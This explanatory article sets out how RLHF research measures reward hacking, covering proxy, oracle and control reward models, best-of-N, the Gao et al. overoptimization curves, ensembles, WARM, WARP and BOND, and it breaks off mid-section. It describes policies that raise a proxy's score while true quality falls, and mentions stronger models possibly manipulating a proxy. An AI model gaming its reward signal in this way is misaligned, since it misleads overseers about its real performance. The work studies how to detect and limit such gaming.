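# RLHF experiments that use the largest available reward model and have no oracle: what their results can show

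## What are reward models, and what is an oracle reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, and the method has since become a standard step in building chat assistants.

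A reward model only approximates what people want, so a rising score may not mean better answers. To check whether the answers have improved, some researchers score them with another reward model that they did not use in training, which they often call an oracle.

### The steps of RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model already trained to predict text on a very large corpus. Developers fine-tune this model on examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used their demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The fine-tuned model is called the supervised fine-tuned policy, or SFT policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible answer $y$.

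Ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Labellers therefore look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. In one example from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record the reason, which could have been accuracy, length or caution. A reward model has to learn from thousands of such pairs which features of an answer people value.

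Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, often the SFT policy itself, by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers with the labellers' choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

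Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is now the answer that the labeller chose. A pair in the right order by two points adds 0.13 to the loss, and the same pair in the wrong order by two points adds 2.13.

Since only differences between scores enter the formula, adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A score of 3 from one reward model and a score of 2 from another therefore can't be compared until they are on a common scale.

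Reward models are also wrong fairly often, even on ordinary answers. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* puts their maximum accuracy in practice at 60–75% on comparisons kept out of training. Some of that shortfall arises because people disagree about which answer is better. When Stiennon and his co-authors judged a subset of the summary pairs themselves, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

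In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, starting from the SFT policy, to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)]$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy more often gives answers that the SFT policy rarely gave. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was under the SFT policy, its log ratio is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty on that answer is about 0.23 points of reward.

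Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model trained. The second reason matters more for what follows, and the exact solution of the objective helps to show why. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it as

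$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Real training only approximates this policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^5$, or about 148, if the first scores half a point higher. It does this whether the first answer is better or the reward model has made a mistake.

### Best-of-N sampling

There is a way to optimise against a reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT policy produces N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The procedure amounts to a new policy, which has a KL of its own from the SFT policy, usually approximated by

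$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula can be derived from each answer's percentile $u$, its rank by score among all the answers the SFT policy might give. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N draws it has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL is the average logarithm of that density under the best-of-N distribution, $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Substituting $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$ gives the formula.

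For N = 16, the KL is $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 2.773 - 0.938$, or about 1.835 nats. It grows slowly as N increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. They show how loose the bound can get using a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even with a very large N, best-of-N can only pick the better output nearly every time, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. At N = 16 the formula already gives more than twice that. The approximation is good when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws, which is reasonable to assume for long free-form answers but not for a prompt that calls for "yes" or "no".

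### Reward hacking and the Pareto front

Reward hacking means that the reward model's score rises while the true quality of the answers falls. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it as optimisation shifting probability towards answers that maximise the training score, $\tilde{r}$, while degrading the true objective, $r^*$, which nobody observes. Gao and colleagues call the effect overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

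A gap between the reward model's score and quality is reward hacking only when quality falls as the score rises. Suppose the score climbs from 0 at the start of a training run to 2 halfway and 4 at the end, while people's ratings, on the same scale, go from 0 to 1 to 1.5. The score overstates the improvement, but the policy does improve throughout, so this is not reward hacking. If the ratings instead go from 0 to 1 and then down to 0.3, the second half of the run is reward hacking, even though the final policy is still better than the SFT policy. Someone who had only the reward model's scores could not tell these two runs apart.

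*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on making reward models more robust, traces reward hacking to two sources. The first is that tired or unsure labellers rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness, and the reward model learns these cues along with quality. The second is that training moves the policy away from the SFT policy, so its answers look less like those in the comparison data, and the scores become less reliable as the policy depends on them more.

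Because extra reward tends to cost extra KL, the final reward alone is a poor basis for comparing training methods. Researchers usually plot reward against KL instead. The KL–reward Pareto front is the set of policies for which no other policy has both a higher reward and a lower KL. Here is a small invented example:

| Policy | KL from the SFT policy (nats) | Reward | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
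| A (the SFT policy) | 0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 0.8 | No: B has more reward at a lower KL |
| D | 6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| E | 15 | 1.9 | Yes |

E has 0.9 points more reward than B but 13 nats more drift, so which is better depends on the use. A new training method improves the front if it produces, for example, a policy with a KL of 5 and a reward of 1.7, which would remove D from the front. On a plot with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, such improvements move the front towards the top left. The rewards come from one particular reward model, though, and a different one could reorder the policies and so change which of them are on the front.

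### Proxy, oracle and control

A proxy reward model is the reward model that the policy is optimized against. Its scores are the $r$ in the training objective or, in best-of-N, determine which response is selected. Every RLHF run has a proxy reward model, even if nobody calls it that.

An oracle reward model stands in for human judges. Experimenters use it to label pairs of answers, train the proxy on those labels, optimise a policy against the proxy, and score the result with the oracle. Tracking true quality throughout a training run takes a great many judgements, which cost much less to get from a model than from people, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model as their source of labels.

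A control reward model scores the policy but is not used to train it or to label the proxy's training data. When the control and the proxy disagree, the experiment's design gives no way to tell which is right, and even when they agree, both may be making the same mistake. A control is more informative the more its errors differ from the proxy's.

The WARM experiments used different sizes of Google's PaLM language model for the proxy, the oracle and the control. Ramé and colleagues trained their proxies from the very small PaLM-XXS. They got the labels by prompting the much larger PaLM-L to choose between summaries, and later used PaLM-L again to compare the finished policies. PaLM-L therefore served as the oracle, although it chose between outputs instead of scoring them. The control was a reward model built on PaLM-XS, which is larger than PaLM-XXS and was pretrained separately. It reached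 80.1% accuracy on test comparisons between summaries from sources that the training data did not cover.

Within the experiment, an oracle's judgement is correct by definition. The proxy is trained on the oracle's labels to reproduce its preferences, so any difference between the two is an error by the proxy and can be measured. But the oracle can still be wrong about what people prefer. Suppose it overrates long answers. The proxy learns the same bias from the labels, the policy's answers get longer, and the proxy and oracle scores both rise. The experiment then appears to succeed, even though readers get padded answers.

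Human labels would narrow this gap without closing it. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense. An oracle trained on such comparisons is a further step removed, since it adds its own errors to the group's preferences. An oracle experiment can show how a policy behaves when it optimises an imperfect copy of a known standard. It can't confirm that the same thing happens when the standard is people, though that is probably a fair inference in many cases.

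Papers use different terms for these models. Gao and colleagues call the model that defines the truth "gold". In the WARM paper, "oracle reward" means the ideal reward that nobody has, "oracle preference metric" means the PaLM-L labeller, and "control" means the held-out PaLM-XS model. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combine the terms, writing that their choice of the largest available reward model "prevents the use of an oracle control RM". From here on, "oracle" means only a model whose labels trained the proxy, whatever a paper calls it, and "control" means only a held-out model whose labels did not. "True quality" means quality as people would judge it.

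A laboratory can use its largest reward model to train a policy or to check one. The model can't reliably check a policy it was used to train, because any answer it mistakenly scored highly during that training will get the same high score in the check.

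## How does an oracle reward model reveal reward hacking?

Researchers first measured reward hacking by asking people. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

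That curve describes only one reward model, and researchers need many curves to find out how it changes with, for example, the amount of training data. If two checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different stages of training) differ by two percentage points in win rate, 5,000 comparisons for each give a standard error of about one point on the difference, which is only just enough to distinguish it from chance. Twenty checkpoints would need 100,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' public dataset has about 65,000, and labellers spent thousands of hours on their training set alone.

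An oracle is much cheaper. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used one to score 2,000 answers every 300 steps during four 6,000-step rounds of training. Scoring the roughly 160,000 answers took about 18 hours on a single GPU.

### The experiment step by step

Gao and colleagues kept the InstructGPT procedure but put a reward model in the labellers' place. Their main experiment has four steps:

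1. An SFT policy with 1.2 billion parameters writes pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The oracle, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, scores both answers in a pair, and the higher score wins. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which the experimenters set aside 10,000 for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learn from the other 90,000. They get only the winner of each pair, not the oracle's scores.
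4. Best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning optimises a policy against one of the proxies. As optimisation proceeds, both the proxy and the oracle score the policy's answers.

Reward models have no common scale, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the SFT policy averaged zero. They also set the variance of the oracle's scores to one and rescaled the proxies to match the oracle's confidence in its choices. After this, the gap between the proxy and oracle scores measures how far the proxy overstates the improvement.

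For best-of-N, one large pool of answers per prompt is enough to draw the whole curve. Sort M answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in position $i$ is the best of a random subset of $n$ only if the subset includes it and the other $n-1$ answers all come from the $i-1$ below it. Weighting each answer's oracle score by the probability of that event gives the expected oracle score at $n$:

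$$\sum_{i=n}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\; r_{\text{oracle}}(y_i)$$

One of the prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy rated highest was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the oracle. Of 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the oracle. Scores on a single prompt vary widely, and on this one the oracle score recovers at larger N, so the pattern only becomes clear in averages over many prompts.

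### The curve and its peak

On average, the oracle score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They fit one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning, where $R$ is the oracle's measure of the gain over the SFT policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

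The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, with larger proxies having a smaller $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails close to the SFT policy. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, where it predicted the oracle scores well.

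The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position, not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

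If optimisation continues far enough past the peak, the whole gain disappears. According to the formulas, this happens at twice the peak's $d$ for best-of-N and at $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak's $d$ for reinforcement learning. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a reinforcement-learning run would peak at $d \approx 2.7$ (a KL of 7.4 nats) with a gain of 0.82, and the gain would fall back to zero at a KL of about 55 nats.

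For a best-of-N example, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, or a KL of 4 nats, which corresponds to N of about 147, and the gain there is 1.0. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to $d$, though not exactly, so let the proxy's gain be $1.2d$:

| N | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain according to the proxy | Gain according to the oracle |
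|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

From N = 147 to N = 1,400, the oracle score drops from 1.00 to 0.94 while the proxy score rises from 2.40 to 3.00. The proxy scores don't show where the oracle score starts to fall. Someone who had only the proxy scores would choose the largest N their compute allowed. At N = 60,000, they would generate 15,000 times as many answers as at N = 4, but the selected answers would be hardly better.

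### Why the oracle score falls

Simple random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is the oracle score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both have normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers with a proxy score of $s$, the average oracle score is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of $X$, the real gain is only 80% of the gain in proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a higher oracle score. The oracle score can fall only if the proxy's errors behave differently from this noise, for example by getting worse in the region where optimisation pushes the policy.

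Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the fall. In their example, longer answers are always better in the comparison data, so the proxy learns that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. They read the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the effect of noise, and mostly attribute $\beta$ to failures on unfamiliar answers. In the invented example, the gap at N = 147 is 1.4 points. On their reading, noise accounts for 0.4 of that and unfamiliar answers for 1.0.

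### Replications with public models

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with public ones in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. All came from Pythia, an open family of language models. The oracle was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the developers of AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for RLHF methods, had trained on human preferences.

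Coste and colleagues also ran their experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed, because human labellers often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more. The oracle score rose and then fell, as in the original study, but with clean labels they found the fall hard to see in best-of-N. They could only run best-of-N up to N = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), and even that took around 700 hours of processor time for 1,000 prompts. A best-of-N curve that shows no fall may therefore not extend to a large enough N.

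The oracle also revealed differences between proxies that were not apparent from their loss on held-out comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained several 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest held-out loss did not lead to reward hacking, while others with lower losses did.

Their main interest was in whether several proxies together, called an ensemble, are harder to exploit than one. They trained five at a time and tried three ways of combining the scores:

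- taking the mean;
- taking the lowest of the five scores;
- taking the mean and subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

The mean offers little protection if one proxy greatly overrates an answer, since the error still raises the average. The other two rules lower the score when the proxies disagree.

With 44-million-parameter proxies, best-of-N using an ensemble reached final oracle scores up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to reward hacking, while the two cautious rules did not. These percentages make the difference sound larger than it would look to a reader. A percentage gain depends on where the scale's zero is, and with noisy labels the ensemble's answers got the higher oracle score in only about 58% of direct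 comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but needed a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$ in the training objective) to prevent it altogether. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. The proxies' own scores could not have shown any of this, because taking the lowest of five scores reduces the reported reward whether or not the answers are better.

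*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also replicates the effect, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter oracle from another open model family, OPT. Reinforcement learning against a single proxy again raised the oracle score and then lowered it. The effect has now appeared in three model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's models.

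### Repeating RLHF in rounds

Developers often try to limit reward hacking by running RLHF several times. They collect new comparisons between the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

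The last term is the benefit of splitting the run, and each additional round adds less to it than the one before. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated RLHF over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and the same 7-billion-parameter oracle as Coste and colleagues. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, once the KL passed about 200, the oracle score fell sharply and became negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth.

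The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting from the SFT policy each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, early damage persisted, and the average oracle score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The shrinking gains fit the $\log k$ term, but this isn't a real test of the formula, because the formula assumes that each round moves the policy further, and the best runs restarted from the SFT policy.

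### Choosing N with an oracle

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used an oracle to find the point at which best-of-N should stop. Their method builds on the percentiles from which the KL formula follows. Let $r(u)$ be the average oracle score of answers at percentile $u$ of the proxy's ranking. The best of N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the expected oracle score is

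$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

and at a peak its derivative is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

Khalaf and colleagues prove that $f$ has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows for a proxy that never causes reward hacking. It does guarantee that if a search finds a peak, there are no others.

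An invented example shows how errors near the top of the ranking do the damage. Let $r(u) = u - 0.5u^{20}$. The oracle score then rises with the proxy's ranking up to about the 89th percentile, where it is 0.84, and falls to 0.5 for the very highest-ranked answers. The integral works out as

$$f(N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{0.5N}{N+20}$$

A single random answer averages 0.48. The average peaks at 0.75 when N = 8, then falls to 0.51 by N = 1,000. The proxy ranks nearly 90% of the answers correctly, yet selection provides almost no benefit when N is large.

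Khalaf and colleagues used data released by Coste and colleagues, which has 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and an oracle score for every answer. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When reward hacking occurred, their method found the best N. They also tested a softer form of best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. In a synthetic test, they made the proxy wrong on only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, and the softer method with well-chosen odds beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% when N was about 50 or more. Choosing the odds or the best N this way requires oracle scores for a sample of answers, so someone with only a proxy can't use the method as it stands.

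### What the design leaves out

An oracle is more consistent than people. In Gao and colleagues' experiment it always picks the same winner from the same pair, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did, makes the data only somewhat more realistic. If the reversals are random, an obvious winner is as likely to lose its label as a narrow one, while people presumably disagree more about close calls. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, unlike a habit that many labellers share, such as trusting a confident tone.

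The oracle also has faults that people don't share. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. An oracle with this bias would pass it on to its proxies. The oracle's scores on the sponge question may reflect a similar fault. The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and the oracle scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 for "A sponge", though few people would rank it higher.

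Gao and colleagues say that their main limitation is this gap between the oracle's labels and what people want. They also warn that the errors of different reward models may be strongly correlated. Their oracle and proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, and the experiments can't detect any errors these models share. Oracle experiments therefore probably understate reward hacking as people would judge it, though the curves don't show by how much.

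All of these experiments also used small models. The largest policy, which Gao and colleagues tried briefly, had 6 billion parameters, and the largest oracle had 7 billion. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and cautioned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

The oracle in these studies is always larger than the proxy, by a factor of two to about 2,000. Experimenters choose a larger oracle to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. As a result, they have only tested proxies weaker than their best reward model, and have not tested what happens when a laboratory trains its policy on the best reward model it has.

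## Why train on the largest reward model and give up the oracle?

Google DeepMind researchers tried both designs in 2024. WARM, in January, trained policies on small reward models and used larger ones as checks. WARP, in June, trained policies on the largest reward model the researchers had. Six of WARM's seven authors also worked on WARP, so they knew what the earlier design could measure when they gave it up.

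### WARM's two checks

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. Where an ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, Ramé and colleagues averaged the models' weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) to make a single reward model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Ramé and colleagues trained ten PaLM-XXS reward models on the same comparisons, in different orders and with slightly different settings, and averaged the weights of the $M$ most accurate. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Averaging works when the networks all start from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning leaves their weights close together, but it doesn't work for networks trained from scratch.

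Ramé and colleagues expected averaging to filter out the quirks of individual training runs. In their simplified two-layer model, if a fraction $p$ of the runs learn a cue, an ensemble gives the cue a weight proportional to $p$, while the averaged model gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. Suppose 90% of runs learn that a good summary covers the main point, and 20% learn an equally strong cue that is an accident of the data. The ensemble weights the useful cue 4.5 times as heavily as the accidental one, and the averaged model weights it about 20 times as heavily. A cue that every run learns keeps its full weight either way. They warn that if each reward model relies mostly on summary length, the average is likely to do the same.

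The policies were PaLM-XS models that summarised Reddit posts. The oracle, PaLM-L, was slow because it wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two summaries, and it judged every pair in both orders so that position would not decide the result. The PaLM-XS control scores each summary separately, which makes it easier to follow a policy through training. The control reached 80.1% accuracy on the same comparisons where the single reward models and the averages scored between about 75% and 77%.

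During reinforcement learning, the control's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the SFT policy. The collapse came later when the proxy averaged more reward models. An ensemble of two reward models did not prevent early reward hacking, and policies trained on it scored well below those trained on an average of two. But in best-of-N sampling, PaLM-L still showed improvement up to N = 1,000.

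After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with WARM, an average of six reward models, beat the SFT policy in 99.8% of PaLM-L's comparisons, the highest rate of any policy. The same checkpoint had a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. That figure probably overstates WARM's advantage slightly, because PaLM-L's judgements were used both to pick the checkpoint and to calculate the win rate, but the gap is still large for policies whose reward models differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy.

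Without the two checks, Ramé and colleagues would have had little basis for several of their findings. They found that averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak, and that WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed. The proxy's score would probably have been highest with the weakest penalty and the longest run, because those give the policy the most freedom to raise it.

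Ramé and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' design, in which the PaLM-XS model labelled the proxies' training data and so acted as the oracle. WARM again did best in best-of-N. But they noticed that this labelling changed how much the reward models differed from one another, which matters because WARM averages them. They used PaLM-L's labels in their main setup because they considered that more realistic.

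### WARP's setup

WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, averages policies instead of reward models. Ramé and colleagues used it to turn Gemma 7B, one of Google's open language models, into a better conversational assistant. One round has three stages:

1. Two copies of the policy train separately on the same prompts in different orders, for 9,000 steps in the first round. The KL penalty measures each copy's drift from a running average of its own weights, not from the SFT policy. At every step, the running average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy.
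2. The two copies are merged into one policy by spherical interpolation, a form of averaging that preserves the size of the changes made in training.
3. The merged policy moves back towards the starting point, usually keeping 30% of the change. The result is the starting point for the next round.

The first stage restrains drift less than RLHF normally does. A past version of the policy loses half its weight in the running average every 69 steps, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. Over 9,000 steps, the penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy moves much more than how far it moves from the SFT policy. In this comparison of penalties, Ramé and colleagues stopped any run that reached a KL of 200.

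The second stage depends on a geometric fact about the two copies. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that training makes to the weights are nearly at right angles and about equally large. An ordinary average, $0.5\,\delta_1 + 0.5\,\delta_2$, is then only 71% as long as either change, so it pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Spherical interpolation uses

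$$\frac{\sin 45^\circ}{\sin 90^\circ}(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \approx 0.71\,\delta_1 + 0.71\,\delta_2$$

which has the original length. It gave higher rewards than the ordinary average, at a slightly higher KL.

The third stage reduces the drift again. Ramé and colleagues show that, under a linear approximation, keeping a fraction $\eta$ of the change leaves at most that fraction of the KL. With $\eta = 0.3$, a merged policy with a KL of 100 nats from the SFT policy would end up with 30 nats or less. They ran five rounds, and both the reward and the KL rose with each round.

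All of these experiments used "a high capacity reward model, the largest available". The paper acknowledges that this reward model matches human preferences accurately only at low KL, and that a policy further from the SFT policy can hack it. It therefore also reports benchmark results and side-by-side comparisons with other models.

They don't say how low the KL has to be. Finding the limit would take a second judge. They couldn't use a limit from another experiment, because KL adds up over the words of an answer, so it depends on the answer's length, and because the position of the peak depends on the proxy. The third stage may bring the final policy back to where the reward model is reliable, but it doesn't undo what the policy learned at higher KL, and some of that could be a weaker form of reward hacking.

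### What the choice rules out

Ramé and colleagues say their choice prevents an "oracle control", but it only rules out a control larger than the proxy. They could still have trained a second reward model of the same size or smaller, from a different pretrained network, and used it only to score the policies.

WARP's reward model was trained on human preferences, so only more human judgements could have served as the oracle. A larger reward model could at most have provided a better control.

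### BOND and the first Gemma models

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), a team that included eight of WARP's ten authors, made a similar choice in *BOND*. BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, so that it gives answers of similar quality without generating N of them each time. For their experiments on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, they used "a large previously trained reward model" and plotted the policies' rewards according to that same model.

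BOND reaches a large N in small steps. The policy learns to imitate the best of two answers from an earlier version of itself, and the process repeats. Choosing the best of two answers that were each already the best of two amounts to choosing the best of four, so $k$ repetitions correspond to $N = 2^k$. The usual approximation for the KL becomes

$$k\log 2 - 1 + 2^{-k}$$

Ten repetitions correspond to an N of 1,024 and a KL of 5.9 nats, and twenty correspond to an N of about a million and a KL of 12.9 nats. The version that Sessa and colleagues used for Gemma has a running average as the earlier policy, as in WARP, so N rises gradually without separate repetitions.

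Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to fix the strength of the KL penalty in advance, because the reward keeps rising while the KL grows steadily. But someone still has to decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that too large an N leads to reward hacking, but their reward curve can't show when that happens. In the invented example with a peak at N = 147, the policy would pass it soon after the seventh doubling.

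The lack of a second reward model also leaves one of their ideas untested. They show that best-of-N is the exact solution of the RLHF objective when the reward is, apart from a small correction for repeated answers, the logarithm of an answer's percentile:

$$r_{\text{BOND}}(y) \approx \log u(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

This reward depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so an extremely high score for a bad answer does no more harm than a score just high enough to rank it first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. The protection can only be partial, since an answer wrongly ranked first still gets the highest reward. To measure how much it helps, researchers would need to score BOND and standard RLHF policies with a model that wasn't used to train either.

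Google used this version of BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. The report on the original Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), describes a separate check in which a "high capacity model" compared the policy's answers with those of baseline models. Google used these comparisons to choose training settings and to limit reward hacking.

At the end, people compared the release candidates with Mistral 7B, another open model, on about 1,000 prompts for creative writing, coding and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma had a 61.2% win rate, and the 2-billion-parameter version had 45%. These results compare two finished models with a competitor, but they don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better, as an oracle curve would.

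### Possible reasons for the choice

WARP gives no reason for using the largest reward model. The closest Ramé and colleagues come to giving one is in WARM, where they write that larger reward models consistently perform better and that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the reward model's quality. The other reasons below are inferences from what the researchers were trying to do.

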